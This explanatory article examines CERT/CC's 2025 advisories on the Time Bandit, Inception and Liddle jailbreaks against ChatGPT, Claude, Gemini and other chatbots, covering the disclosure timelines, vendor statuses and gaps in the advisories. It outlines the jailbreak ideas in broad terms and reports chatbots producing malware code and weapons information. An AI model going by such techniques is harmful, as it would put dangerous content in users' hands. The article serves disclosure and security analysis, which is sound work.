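# CERT/CC's 2025 advisories on jailbreaks that worked across AI chatbots

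## What CERT/CC does and what a jailbreak is

The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), part of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, connects people who find software flaws with the vendors who can fix them. CERT/CC says it has done this work since its founding in 1988. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) sponsors it. When a case is ready to be made public, CERT/CC publishes an advisory called a vulnerability note. In January and April 2025, it published two notes on jailbreaks, prompts that got AI chatbots to answer requests their vendors meant them to refuse. The January note covered only OpenAI's ChatGPT, while the April note named eight services from competing companies.

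Both notes follow the form that CERT/CC uses for any other flaw, with a list of vendors and a label beside each one. CERT/CC designed that form for ordinary software, and parts of it don't fit chatbots well.

### One flaw, from report to published note

On 7 April 2026 the Red Team at Okta, a company that sells login and identity software, reported a weakness in how some web servers handle HTTP/2, one of the protocols browsers use to fetch web pages. HTTP/2 lets a browser limit how much data a server may send it at a time. An attacker can set that limit to zero and keep requesting large files. Some servers then prepare each response in full and hold it in memory, unable to send it, until the memory runs out. *HTTP2Crash* (2026) explains that the attack breaks no rule of the protocol. The attack also worked against products from several unrelated companies, the situation in which a coordinator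 is most useful. Without one, Okta's team would have had to find the right contact at dozens of vendors and get them all to agree on a publication date.

Okta filed its report through VINCE, the web platform that CERT/CC released in May 2020 for handling cases. CERT/CC's *Case Handling* describes the steps. A finder fills in a form and receives a tracking number, and the report stays "pending" while CERT/CC's coordinators check it and ask the finder questions. They may turn down a valid report because its severity is low or they lack the time. If they accept it, they open a case and add the vendors they suspect are affected. Each vendor gets an email and can then join a private discussion with the finder, the coordinators and the other vendors. CERT/CC asks each vendor whether the flaw is real, whether a release already fixes it, when a fix might arrive if not, and whether the vendor needs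 more information.

CERT/CC's *Denial-of-service vulnerability in HTTP/2 servers via stalled flow-control conditions* (2026) records the dates of one case. CERT/CC first wrote to the Internet Engineering Task Force and its HTTP working group, which maintain the protocol's specification, on 14 April. It notified most vendors on 5 May. The maintainers of the Go programming language and of HAProxy, a program that spreads web traffic across servers, replied the same day that the flaw did not affect them. GitHub answered on 13 May that it could not reproduce the impact. Citrix's statement, dated 15 July, one day before publication, lists the repaired versions and a setting that many customers must also change by hand. The HTTP working group objected to being included in the case, saying that the fault lay with the engineers who built the servers and not with the specification. CERT/CC printed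 the objection in full, as it does with any vendor's statement.

During the embargo, the weeks between notification and publication, everyone in the case keeps the flaw private while vendors write and test fixes. If a company's product contains another company's code, CERT/CC tries to get the fix to the company using the code before the public learns of the flaw. Until publication, only the coordinators can read a vendor's status and statement, unless the vendor chooses to share them. The coordinators usually circulate a draft note one to two weeks before the planned publication date.

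CERT/CC published this note, numbered VU#885548, on 16 July 2026. It describes the flaw, gives general advice on fixing it, credits Okta and includes an entry for each vendor. Vendors can add or change a statement after publication, and eCosCentric replied the next day.

### The 45-day deadline

Under its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, CERT/CC publishes by default 45 days after the initial report, whether or not a patch exists. In its guidance on coordination, however, CERT/CC starts the 45 days at its first attempt to contact the vendor. For Okta's flaw, the 45 days ended on 22 May if counted from the report, and on 19 June if counted from the notice that most vendors received.

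CERT/CC met neither date. It published 100 days after the report and did not explain the delay in its note. Under its policy, CERT/CC negotiates dates with vendors and may publish early if attackers are already using a flaw, or late if the repair means changing a standard or a core part of an operating system. The delay was not unique. In 2025 researchers at Tel Aviv University found another HTTP/2 flaw, which they named MadeYouReset. Forster, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) wrote in *MadeYouReset* that their employer, the network company Cloudflare, learned of it in May through coordinated disclosure. The public learned of it on 13 August, at least 74 days later. It is safer to treat the 45 days as a starting point for negotiation than as a date anyone can rely on.

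CERT/CC thinks its 45-day limit is already tough for a large organisation, so a shorter one would not produce faster repairs. It also sees a need to publish, because if nobody does, finders often feel that they have to go public themselves to make a vendor act. A finder who brings a case to CERT/CC accepts CERT/CC's control over its own note but still owns the information and can disclose it at any time.

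If a vendor does not respond, CERT/CC sends a reminder, tries to warn companies that build on the vendor's product, and then publishes. CERT/CC's *For Reporters* confirms that it can do all this without the vendor's involvement. The policy does not require vendors to respond, and the only consequence it provides for is publication.

### Affected, Not Affected and Unknown

Each vendor in a note has a status for each flaw. The vendor chooses the status in VINCE, and the coordinators approve it. Until someone chooses one, the status is Unknown. CERT/CC can also mark a vendor as Affected itself if it has strong evidence, such as first-hand knowledge. It accepts a vendor's claim to be Not Affected unless it has strong evidence to the contrary, according to its guide to the parts of a note. If the two sides still disagree, the coordinators can add their own comment, called an addendum.

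*Affected* means that at least one of the vendor's products has, or once had, the flaw. CERT/CC's *For Vendors* explicitly includes products the vendor has already repaired, products it no longer supports, and flaws it has decided not to fix. A vendor's status therefore stays Affected after a repair.

*Not Affected* is for vendors whose products never had the flaw. CERT/CC warns that a vendor can hardly justify this label if it recommends any action in response to the report, even a review. The April 2024 version of CERT/CC's page lacks these detailed definitions, so the AI companies that received notices in early 2025 may not have had them. The rule that a repair leaves the status unchanged predates these definitions.

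*Unknown* is the easiest label to misread. CERT/CC's *Field Descriptions* gives several reasons for it: the vendor has not replied, CERT/CC has not yet processed the reply, or CERT/CC never contacted the vendor because it could not find a security contact. Vendors may also choose Unknown themselves, while they investigate or because their own policy defines the terms differently. The label therefore does not show whether a product is vulnerable or whether the vendor ignored the report. CERT/CC's note on MadeYouReset lists Cisco as Unknown but includes a statement from Cisco beneath the label. The same note lists Cloudflare as Unknown, although Forster and colleagues wrote publicly that Cloudflare had checked its systems and found them not susceptible.

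A "Notified" date beside the label usually shows that CERT/CC contacted the vendor, and a statement date shows that the vendor replied in some form. An "Unknown" label with no statement date is not unusual for an AI company, since it is common even among companies with large security teams. In the note on Okta's flaw, more than forty organisations have this entry, including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft.

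### CVE IDs, severity scores and CSAF

A CVE ID identifies a flaw in a public catalogue, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, so that everyone can refer to it by the same name. Many vendors can assign CVE IDs to flaws in their own products. CERT/CC lets them do so first and assigns the ID itself if they decline or cannot. Okta's discovery received three IDs, one for Meta's Proxygen software, one for F5's BIG-IP and one for the general problem. A flaw without a CVE ID gets the note's number plus a suffix, such as VU#667211.1 in the April 2025 note on chatbots.

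Severity scores usually follow the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10. INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists MadeYouReset at 7.5, or "high". CERT/CC stopped issuing such scores in May 2020, so the lack of one in a 2025 note does not indicate how serious the flaw is.

The Common Security Advisory Framework (CSAF) is a standard, machine-readable format for advisories that lets a company automatically compare new advisories with the products it uses. CERT/CC's CSAF files support only two status values, "known affected" and "known not affected", so they omit vendors marked Unknown. For example, the web page on Okta's flaw lists Apple and Google, but the CSAF file has no entry for either.

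### Jailbreaks, transferable and universal

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a language model that gets it to give answers its safeguards are meant to prevent. It generally works by placing a request in a context where the model's training no longer makes it refuse.

A jailbreak is universal if it works across many kinds of forbidden request, and transferable if it works on different vendors' models with little or no change. A jailbreak can be both, but the two properties are easy to confuse. Suppose three publishers each run a chatbot about their novels, and each has set its chatbot to refuse to reveal an ending, write a sequel or recite a whole chapter. A prompt that gets all of these out of one publisher's chatbot but fails on the others is universal but not transferable. A prompt that gets the ending out of all three chatbots, but nothing else, is transferable but not universal.

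Coordinators are needed when a jailbreak is transferable, meaning that it works on more than one company's model. A company can deal with a universal jailbreak alone if it affects only that company's model. If someone reports a transferable jailbreak to only one company, the others remain exposed, and that company's announcement of a fix may alert people who will try the same prompt elsewhere. CERT/CC's April 2025 note, *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks*, describes transferable jailbreaks, since nearly identical wording worked on several companies' services. Companies that don't develop models can also be affected. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* notes that a flaw in one model may recur in dozens of products that other firms have built on the same technology.

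### Why a hosted chatbot differs from installed software

MadeYouReset affected both hosted services and installed programs, and vendors repaired the two differently. Fastly, which delivers websites through its own network of servers, finished deploying its fix across that network on 2 June 2025. Its customers had nothing to install. The makers of Varnish, a program that website operators run on their own machines, released repaired versions of the free edition on 13 August and listed the vulnerable ones, and each operator then had to upgrade. Publication matters much more for installed programs, because operators who never hear of a flaw will not install the repair. Rough timelines from the security firm SRLabs reflect this difference, with about two weeks for a hosted web application and one to two months for software that companies install.

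The big chatbots are hosted services, so a vendor can change one for every user at once, perhaps within hours, and an outsider may not be able to tell. Varnish operators can compare their version number with a list, but a chatbot may keep the same public name through many changes to the model and the filters around it. The April 2025 note names services but gives no version numbers, so a later reader cannot tell exactly what the finders tested or whether the current product is the same. CERT/CC's rules still count a hosted vendor as Affected after it has repaired its service, and the note on MadeYouReset lists Fastly that way.

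A quick fix can also be shallow, as a comparison with web servers shows. In 2023 attackers used a technique called Rapid Reset, in which they opened requests and cancelled them at once. The servers kept working on the cancelled requests, although these no longer counted towards the limit on open ones. Varnish's developers responded by limiting how many cancellations a session could contain. Varnish Cache's *VSV00017 Varnish HTTP/2 Made You Reset Attack* (2025) acknowledges that a later attack, MadeYouReset, got around this limit. The attacker sent faulty messages that made the server itself cancel the requests, and the limit only caught cancellations by the client. Akamai avoided the problem, which its *A Coordinated Response to MadeYouReset HTTP/2 Protocol Attacks* attributes to a 2023 fix that was more robust than simply counting the client's cancellations.

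A chatbot vendor that blocks the exact wording in a report is in much the same position as Varnish was after 2023. The reported prompt stops working, but a paraphrase may still work. A finder who retries the original prompt and gets a refusal can conclude little more than that this wording failed this time.

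## Time Bandit: the January 2025 note on ChatGPT

On 30 January 2025 CERT/CC published VU#733789, *ChatGPT-4o contains security bypass vulnerability through time and search functions*, about a jailbreak known as Time Bandit. According to the note, the technique confuses the model about the historical period in which a conversation is set, until it answers requests that its safeguards should block. Dave Kuszmar, a freelance AI security researcher, had found the jailbreak in November 2024 and then struggled to find anyone who would take his report.

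### From OpenAI to CERT/CC

Kuszmar was studying how AI models reach their decisions when he noticed that GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, could not work out the current date without running code. He told the technology news site BleepingComputer how he then tried to report the flaw. The site's January 2025 article also appears as Digitpatrox's *Time Bandit ChatGPT jailbreak bypasses safeguards on sensitive topics*. He contacted OpenAI but could not reach anyone who would take the disclosure. He was referred to Bugcrowd, the company that runs OpenAI's bug bounty, but did not file a report there because he thought the flaw and the information it could release were too sensitive for a third party. He then tried CISA, the FBI and other government agencies, none of which helped, and said that for weeks it felt as if he was "physically being crushed to death".

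BleepingComputer tried to contact OpenAI on Kuszmar's behalf in December, got no response, and referred him to VINCE. CERT/CC notified OpenAI on 16 December, so the site probably made its attempt in the first half of that month, which would have given OpenAI about two weeks at most to answer. According to BleepingComputer, the report through VINCE did establish contact.

Kuszmar is the only source for his early attempts to reach a person at OpenAI and his appeals to the government agencies. BleepingComputer printed no comment from CISA or the FBI. The German technology site Heise wrote more bluntly in *ChatGPT* that OpenAI had apparently ignored the problem for a long time, but it relied on the same interview. Kuszmar had to hear about VINCE from journalists. If his account is right, CISA missed an easy chance to refer him to CERT/CC, which it sponsors.

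The referral to Bugcrowd is easier to corroborate, because the security company Tenable recorded being sent there the same month. Tenable had found a flaw that could let an attacker steal what ChatGPT remembers about a user, and it logged its exchanges with OpenAI in *OpenAI ChatGPT “Command Memories” Injection via SearchGPT*. It asked for a security contact on 23 December 2024 and got an automatic reply pointing to Bugcrowd. A week later OpenAI sent it there twice more, even after Tenable had explained that it could not use the platform, and wrote that the bounty programme was "the only way for us to assist you". Later that day an OpenAI employee told Tenable it had been using the correct address, and Tenable sent its report.

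OpenAI did accept some reports by email around the time BleepingComputer was getting no answer. On 10 December, six days before CERT/CC's notice, Tenable asked for a contact about a different flaw, a way around ChatGPT's check for unsafe links. According to Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT url_safe Mechanism Bypass* (2025), OpenAI asked for the report in the same email thread and acknowledged it that day. BleepingComputer did not publish the addresses that it and Kuszmar had tried. A security company reporting a fairly conventional flaw may also have had an easier time than a lone researcher reporting a jailbreak.

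Bugcrowd was a poor place to report this flaw anyway, because OpenAI excluded jailbreaks from its bounty programme when it opened in April 2023, as SC Media noted in *ChatGPT jailbreak method uses virtual time travel to breach forbidden topics*. Kuszmar cannot have objected to all third parties, since CERT/CC is one too, but dropping his objection earlier might not have got him far.

CERT/CC published the note 45 days after it notified OpenAI, the default period in its policy. It had fewer reasons to wait than it later had with Okta's HTTP/2 flaw, because only one vendor was involved and ChatGPT is a hosted service. Neither the note nor the press coverage gives the date of OpenAI's first reply.

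An accepted report did not guarantee a fix. Tenable asked for an update on the link-checking flaw six times between 17 December and 4 March. Its log records no answer, only that OpenAI added another person to the conversation on 3 January. The flaw was still open when Tenable published. Kuszmar's case at least led to a public statement and some change to the product. CERT/CC's deadline may have helped, but OpenAI also knew that a news site was working on the story, and the effects of the two can't be separated.

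### What CERT/CC saw in its own test

CERT/CC staff reproduced Kuszmar's jailbreak several times in a row. Each time, ChatGPT removed the prompt, with a notice that the prompt violated usage policies, and then answered it anyway.

CERT/CC did not explain this behaviour. Most likely, one part of the service flagged the prompt as forbidden while another part kept writing the answer. If so, OpenAI's detection worked in these tests, but the service failed to stop the reply. A company that judged a fix only by counting removed prompts would have scored these tests as successes, even though the user had received the forbidden answer.

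CERT/CC split the jailbreak into two flaws, VU#733789.1 and VU#733789.2. One worked through direct prompts without a login, and the other used ChatGPT's web search feature, which required an account. OpenAI can suspend an account but has less control over anonymous visitors, so the version without a login was probably harder to police. Neither flaw has a CVE ID, and OpenAI's policy on assigning those IDs excludes jailbreaks.

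In its own tests, BleepingComputer got ChatGPT to write code for malware that changes its own form. ChatGPT also gave sensitive information on nuclear topics and weapons in tests by the site and Kuszmar. The site did not report running the code or having an expert check the other answers. Its tests are good evidence that the safeguards failed, but much weaker evidence of how much the answers would have helped a criminal.

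CERT/CC warned that a motivated attacker could use the jailbreak to mass-produce phishing emails and malware, using a legitimate service to hide the activity. It reported no cases of this happening.

### "Mitigated", by a vendor marked Unknown

CERT/CC wrote under the heading "Solution" that OpenAI "has mitigated this vulnerability", and it quoted an OpenAI spokesperson. But in the vendor entry further down the page, it listed OpenAI as Unknown for both flaws and added: "We have not received a statement from the vendor." Someone who read only one of these passages might think the matter was closed or that OpenAI had never answered.

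In the quoted statement, OpenAI gives thanks for the disclosure, says it does not want people to use its models for malicious purposes, and says it is constantly working to make them more robust against jailbreaks. It does not claim to have fixed Time Bandit. The word "mitigated" comes from CERT/CC, which did not date or describe the mitigation or give results from a second test.

It is also unclear how the quotation reached CERT/CC. OpenAI sent BleepingComputer almost the same statement, but CERT/CC's version reads "We appreciate you for disclosing your findings", while BleepingComputer's reads "We appreciate the researcher for disclosing their findings". CERT/CC is therefore unlikely to have copied the sentence from the published article, because someone would have had to rewrite a remark about Kuszmar as one addressed to him. OpenAI more likely wrote to Kuszmar or to CERT/CC and adapted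 the text for reporters. SC Media reported that OpenAI provided the statement to CERT/CC, but it printed CERT/CC's wording exactly, so it may have inferred this from the note. CERT/CC wrote only that a spokesperson had "provided" the statement, without naming the recipient.

If OpenAI did reply directly, a spokesperson could have emailed a few sentences while nobody at the company filled in its entry in VINCE, leaving it at the default of Unknown. That might explain the contradiction, and both parts of the note would then be technically accurate.

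CERT/CC could still have cleared this up, because it had reproduced the flaw itself. Under its current guidance, that is enough to mark a vendor as Affected, whether or not the flaw has been fixed.

CERT/CC released the note at 14:43 UTC and had reached the fourth revision by 20:32 the same day, but it did not publish a list of the changes. It may have added the quotation late without checking it against the vendor entry, though this is a guess.

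Press tests suggest that OpenAI had at best partly mitigated the jailbreak. BleepingComputer retested it the day before publishing its article and found that it still worked. The site described only one countermeasure, ChatGPT's deletion of some prompts, which CERT/CC had also seen, but acknowledged that there might be others it did not know about. It also learned that OpenAI was still adding improvements and could not commit to a date for a full fix. SC Media, citing BleepingComputer, put the last successful attempt on Thursday morning, the day of the note. Heise reported that the jailbreak still worked with a few small additional tricks, but this looks like a misreading, because the additions in BleepingComputer's report were OpenAI's countermeasures and the attacker needed nothing extra.

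At the time of publication, OpenAI had taken some measures against Time Bandit, but the jailbreak still worked. CERT/CC's sentence about mitigation is defensible, because in security writing "mitigate" can mean to reduce a danger without removing it. It can still mislead readers, because it appears where a note on installed software would usually name the repaired version.

### The revision of July 2026

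In April 2026, CERT/CC's list of notes showed that the Time Bandit note was last updated on 30 January 2025. The three notes just above it in the list, also from January 2025, were about a program that starts up computers, the file-copying tool Rsync and a set of network tunnelling protocols. CERT/CC had updated all three between July and September 2025.

CERT/CC issued the fifth revision on 27 July 2026. The accompanying CSAF file refers readers to BleepingComputer's report and an essay by Kuszmar in *IEEE Spectrum*, an engineering magazine. The essay had come out on 14 July and may well have prompted the revision.

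Kuszmar's essay *How I Turned AI to the Dark Side* (2026) goes beyond Time Bandit to describe several systemic vulnerabilities that let him get dangerous instructions from nearly all the major language models. He wants companies to slow deployment and be more open, and he calls for large-scale research into the models' safety before society depends on them further. In his opening example, as recounted in AInauten News's *How I Turned AI to the Dark Side* (2026), Kuszmar and a colleague, Matthew Gore-Kormanik, were playing *Fortnite* when its Darth Vader character told them how to count cards in blackjack and how to make napalm. Game studios that put chatbots into characters also have to worry about jailbreaks, so they have a stake in such reports too.

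With this reference, CERT/CC pointed readers to a claim about the whole industry without adopting that claim. It left unchanged the note's description, which covered only ChatGPT, as well as the undated sentence about mitigation and the quotation from OpenAI. A reader of the note in the summer of 2026 could learn what Kuszmar had gone on to argue, but not whether CERT/CC had ever tried the jailbreak again.

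The CSAF file still gives no status for OpenAI. Such files leave out vendors marked Unknown, and OpenAI is the only vendor in this case, so the vendor list is empty. The file also gives both flaws the same number, VU#733789, without the suffixes that distinguish them on the web page. A company that matches advisories by software would find no entry for ChatGPT, which appears only in the title and text.

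### One vendor, and a hint of another

Jailbreaks were not new in January 2025. Users of cybercrime forums often discussed them, according to SC Media, which also cited an estimate by the firm Pillar Security that about 20 per cent of jailbreak attacks on language models succeed. Heise also considered methods such as Time Bandit nothing new. CERT/CC could have rejected the report as minor, and OpenAI's bounty programme excluded this kind of flaw. But CERT/CC handled it as it would a flaw in a web server, with private notice to the vendor, a test and a publication date. After that, it could hardly reject a later jailbreak on the ground that jailbreaks are not vulnerabilities.

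The case was easy to coordinate because CERT/CC had only one company to contact and no other vendor to wait for. But the flaw may have extended beyond ChatGPT. BleepingComputer reported that Kuszmar also tried Time Bandit on Google's Gemini and got past its safeguards to a limited degree, though he could not get the specific detail that ChatGPT had given. CERT/CC did not mention Gemini in its note or list Google as a vendor, perhaps because it never heard of the result or thought it too weak to act on. The public learned of a possible weakness in Gemini from an article about ChatGPT, and Google does not appear among the companies that CERT/CC warned in advance. The jailbreaks in CERT/CC's April note did work across vendors, so it had to deal with OpenAI's competitors as well.

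## The April 2025 note: two jailbreaks across eight chatbot services

On 25 April 2025, twelve weeks after the Time Bandit note, CERT/CC published VU#667211, which covers two jailbreaks. Dave Kuszmar, who had also found Time Bandit, reported the first and named it Inception. It asks a chatbot to imagine a scenario in which its safeguards no longer seem to apply. Jacob Liddle reported the second, which has no name and starts by asking a chatbot how it should not answer a request. CERT/CC listed eight services as vulnerable to Inception, and all of them except Meta AI as vulnerable to Liddle's jailbreak.

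| Service | Company | Inception | Liddle's jailbreak | CERT/CC notified the company | Days before publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | OpenAI | Listed | Listed | 6 March | 50 |
| Claude | Anthropic | Listed | Listed | 6 March | 50 |
| Copilot | Microsoft | Listed | Listed | No entry | – |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek | Listed | Listed | 6 March | 50 |
| Gemini | Google | Listed | Listed | 6 March | 50 |
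| Grok | X | Listed | Listed | 8 April | 17 |
| Meta AI | Meta | Listed | Not listed | 18 March | 38 |
| Mistral | Mistral AI | Listed | Listed | 6 March | 50 |

Liddle's jailbreak may have failed on Meta AI, or nobody may have tried it there. The lists come from CERT/CC's description of the flaws and don't always match the statuses in the vendor entries. For example, DeepSeek's status for Inception is Not Affected.

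### From shared wording to a "systemic weakness"

CERT/CC's main technical claim is that both jailbreaks work on several models "with almost the exact same syntax", which it took as a sign of "a systemic weakness within many popular AI systems". A few lines later it dropped the "almost" and wrote of "the exact same syntax". The difference matters to an attacker because anyone can paste a text that works everywhere into any of the services, but if each service needs small changes, someone has to find them first, which could take anywhere from a minute to an evening.

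The inference is reasonable but limited. It would be odd for nearly the same words to exploit unrelated mistakes by eight companies, so a shared cause is more likely. The companies train their models on much of the same public text and use similar methods to teach them to refuse. Okta's HTTP/2 flaw affected unrelated companies because their engineers had all built servers to one specification. Chatbots have no such specification, and CERT/CC did not suggest what else they might have in common.

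"Systemic" can mean that many systems share a weakness, or that the weakness comes from how such systems are built. A list of affected services is good evidence for the first claim but only indirect evidence for the second. DeepSeek disputed the second claim in its reply.

The list is also weaker evidence than eight independent results would be. Microsoft built Copilot on OpenAI's models, so Copilot and ChatGPT may have failed for the same reason. CERT/CC named no service that resisted Inception, so readers can't tell how many services the finders tried. The summary of Inception in CERT/CC's CSAF file mentions only Gemini, ChatGPT and DeepSeek. These may be examples, or they may be the services in Kuszmar's original report, with the other five added as testing continued.

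Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, tried jailbreaks on 17 consumer AI products and found all of them vulnerable in some way. This makes a common weakness more plausible, but it doesn't show that the same wording works on all of them, which is the more specific claim in CERT/CC's note.

Inception also seems to have had a forerunner, which CERT/CC did not mention. Promptfoo's *Nested-Scene LLM Jailbreak* (2023), an entry in a catalogue of attacks on language models, describes a November 2023 paper on DeepInception, a technique that used a similar idea and worked on models from Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. The entry also lists GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, so Promptfoo must have extended it later. If Kuszmar's jailbreak is a variant of DeepInception, the weakness had been public for well over a year when CERT/CC published. That would be stronger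 evidence of a deep problem than the number of services affected, because the vendors had time to address it.

### No success rates, versions or test dates

In April, unlike in January, CERT/CC reported no test of its own. It also gave no success rates, model versions or test dates. Its staff may still have tried the jailbreaks, since coordinators check a report before they accept a case, but the published claims are based on what Kuszmar and Liddle told them. The only outside link in CERT/CC's data file for the note is to Kuszmar's personal website.

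Kien Do, a software developer at the security company Trend Micro, later published the kind of figures that the April note lacks. He tested one jailbreak against 11 models from four providers. The providers' interfaces blocked it for three models, and the other eight were at least partly vulnerable. The jailbreak succeeded most often on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, at a rate of 15.7 per cent. If CERT/CC had reported this result in the style of its April note, it would have listed eight affected models without saying that the jailbreak failed about five times in six even on the most vulnerable one.

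A low success rate can still be enough for a patient attacker. If each attempt had an independent 15.7 per cent chance of success, ten attempts would produce at least one success about 82 per cent of the time. Real attempts are unlikely to be independent, because a model may refuse some requests every time and answer others almost every time. Separate rates for each kind of request would be more informative than an average, and would give a vendor a baseline for measuring its fix.

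A useful test would have measured how often each chatbot answered the same requests without a jailbreak. Chatbots answer many questions about drugs or malware because the questions are harmless, so some apparent successes may be answers the chatbot would have given anyway.

The note would also have been more useful with model versions and test dates. In the spring of 2025, ChatGPT users could choose between several models, and Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March, after CERT/CC had notified the company but before it published the note. Results from a February test might not apply to the Gemini that people were using in late April. On its *Vulnerability Reporting Form*, CERT/CC asks finders for the version they tested and tells them to write "unknown" if they don't have it. Kuszmar and Liddle may not have known the versions, or CERT/CC may have left them out of the note.

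CERT/CC had a good reason not to print the prompts, which would have helped people misuse the services. That reason doesn't apply to leaving out dates, versions and rates.

### "Low severity on their own"

CERT/CC called the jailbreaks "of low severity on their own", a phrase it had not used about Time Bandit, but wrote that their systemic nature raises the risk. It said an attacker could obtain, among other things, instructions on controlled substances, weapons, phishing emails and malware.

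The two statements are compatible. One use of a jailbreak gives one person a piece of text. It doesn't open anybody else's account or take a server down, as Okta's attack could. If only one chatbot has the weakness, its vendor can end the problem. When eight have it, the text is no more dangerous, but it is harder to cut off because an attacker refused by one service can move on to the next.

CERT/CC probably published the note because the jailbreaks were broad in scope and its involvement would add a lot. Its disclosure policy considers both factors as well as severity, which was low and could have been a reason to turn the reports away. The jailbreaks concerned most of the best-known chatbots, and Kuszmar had struggled in 2024 to get a report to just one of their makers. CERT/CC did not give its reasons for publishing.

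It is harder to say whether "low" was right. CERT/CC did not report that anyone had checked whether the answers about weapons or malware were accurate or went beyond what a search engine would find. If the jailbreaks produced working instructions that are hard to get elsewhere, "low" was too mild even for a single service.

### No CVE ID and no score

CERT/CC's data file for the note lists no CVE IDs or severity scores. CERT/CC had stopped issuing scores by then, so their absence doesn't indicate how severe the jailbreaks were.

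The missing CVE ID most likely means that CERT/CC considered the jailbreaks ineligible, though it did not say so. Its policy is that every eligible flaw it coordinates should get a CVE ID.

CERT/CC had no general objection to giving CVE IDs to flaws in AI products. Its *PandasAI interactive prompt function can be exploited to run arbitrary Python code* (2025) appeared in February, between the two jailbreak notes, and has the same author, Christopher Cullen. PandasAI is a programming library that lets people question their data in ordinary language. Researchers at the chip company NVIDIA found that a malicious prompt could make it run an attacker's code on the computer where it was installed. The note lists a CVE ID, CVE-2024-12366, and the vulnerable versions, 2.4.3 and earlier, and describes the new security settings that users can choose. A chatbot jailbreak has no installed version to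 list, and it gives the attacker forbidden text rather than control of a computer.

NVIDIA has argued on its developer blog that CVE IDs should generally cover applications and frameworks, because the statistical behaviour of a model is not a vulnerability by CVE's definition. Minutes of the CVE Board, which oversees the catalogue, record a similar view from its AI working group, that most issues arise in applications of models rather than in the models themselves. This doesn't quite settle whether the jailbreaks in CERT/CC's note qualify for CVE IDs, because ChatGPT and Copilot are applications, with filters and other software around a model, and CERT/CC did not establish which part had failed.

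The lack of an ID makes it harder for two companies to check whether they are discussing the same flaw, especially in the case of Liddle's jailbreak, which has no name. For that one, they have only CERT/CC's own number, VU#667211.2.

### Fifty days' notice for five companies, 17 for X

CERT/CC notified Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI on 6 March. Its default 45-day disclosure period ended on 20 April, Easter Sunday, and it published the note five days later, on Friday 25 April.

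Meta and X had less notice. CERT/CC wrote to Meta on 18 March and to X on 8 April, when 33 of the 50 days had passed. If it had counted the 45 days separately for each company, Meta would have had until 2 May and X until 23 May. CERT/CC evidently counted from the first notices. It had little choice, because the whole case had a single publication date and each company added late would otherwise have delayed the warning about all the others.

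Seventeen days may still have been enough for X to block the reported wording, but retraining a model to resist the underlying technique would probably take longer.

CERT/CC did not explain the staggered dates. The finders may have kept testing after the first notices, and CERT/CC may have added Meta and X when the jailbreaks worked on their services too. The order of the two reports could also explain Meta's later notice, because its chatbot appears only on the list for Inception. If Liddle reported first, CERT/CC would have had no reason to write to Meta until it heard from Kuszmar. That would not explain the delay for X, since Grok is on both lists.

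CERT/CC may also have been unsure whom to contact, because another company, xAI, develops Grok and had announced its purchase of X on 28 March, eleven days before the notice. CERT/CC may also have sent earlier messages by other means, which the date in the note would not reflect.

### Copilot without Microsoft

CERT/CC put Microsoft's Copilot on both lists of services but gave Microsoft no vendor entry. The note therefore has no notification date, statement, or "Unknown" label for the company.

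CERT/CC probably had a way to contact Microsoft, which is one of the world's largest software vendors and later appeared in CERT/CC's note on Okta's flaw. It may have assumed that a notice to OpenAI would cover Copilot, written to Microsoft outside VINCE, or added Copilot to the text late and forgotten the vendor entry. The layout is weak evidence for the last explanation, since Copilot is indented under Claude in both lists, as though it were an Anthropic product, and the data file has a stray second bullet mark before the name.

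If CERT/CC never told Microsoft, it fell short of its own policy, which is to forward reports to affected vendors as soon as practical and try to warn them before publishing. Notifying OpenAI would not necessarily have protected Copilot's users, because OpenAI could have stopped the jailbreaks with a filter in ChatGPT, which would not have covered another company's product built on the same models.

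### The revision of 29 April and the press

CERT/CC released the note at 13:48 UTC on 25 April and issued its third revision at 17:37 UTC on 29 April. It did not publish a list of changes, and the history in the CSAF file shows only the latest revision. Every vendor entry was last updated on 25 April, so the later edit probably changed the text, not the statuses. CERT/CC did not add an entry for Microsoft.

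The press had picked up the note by then, with mixed accuracy. CyberMaterial's *AI Vulnerabilities Found in Major Platforms* (2025), published on 28 April, called the jailbreaks "two critical vulnerabilities", although CERT/CC had rated them low. The Hacker News' *New Reports Uncover Jailbreaks, Unsafe Code, and Data Theft Risks* (2025), published a day later, quoted CERT/CC's descriptions correctly but named only seven of the eight services, leaving out DeepSeek. The writer may have omitted it because of its Not Affected label, or by mistake.

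Cyber Security News' *New Inception Jailbreak Attack Bypasses ChatGPT, DeepSeek, Gemini, Grok, & Copilot* named all eight services and reported the low severity. It also said CERT/CC had attributed the jailbreaks' success to the models' tendency to be helpful and their ability to keep track of context. The note's current text doesn't include this explanation, which CERT/CC may have removed in a revision or the writer may have added. The article also says that internal investigations at the vendors were "reportedly underway", but cites no source.

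Cyber Security News otherwise followed the note closely and copied its mistakes. It repeated CERT/CC's misspelling of Kuszmar's name as "Kuzsmar". Its list of companies that had not yet made a public statement matches CERT/CC's vendor entries, so it leaves out Microsoft even though Copilot is in the headline.

BleepingComputer had tested Time Bandit itself in January, but neither The Hacker News nor Cyber Security News reported trying the April jailbreaks, so their readers had only CERT/CC's account to rely on.

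## How the vendors answered the April note

CERT/CC notified seven companies about the April jailbreaks, and only DeepSeek gave a statement for the note. DeepSeek denied that the report described an architectural flaw, and its status for Inception is Not Affected. The other six (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral AI, OpenAI and X) have the status Unknown for both jailbreaks. These entries don't match the note's "Solution" section, which says that "various affected vendors" had provided statements and changed their services.

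| Company | CERT/CC's description of the flaws | Vendor entry | Vendor data in the CSAF file |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Vulnerable to both | Not Affected by Inception, Unknown for Liddle's jailbreak | Known not affected by Inception |
| Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI, OpenAI, X | Vulnerable to both | Unknown for both | Absent |
| Meta | Vulnerable to Inception | Unknown for both | Absent |
| Microsoft | Vulnerable to both | No entry | Absent |

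### DeepSeek's reply

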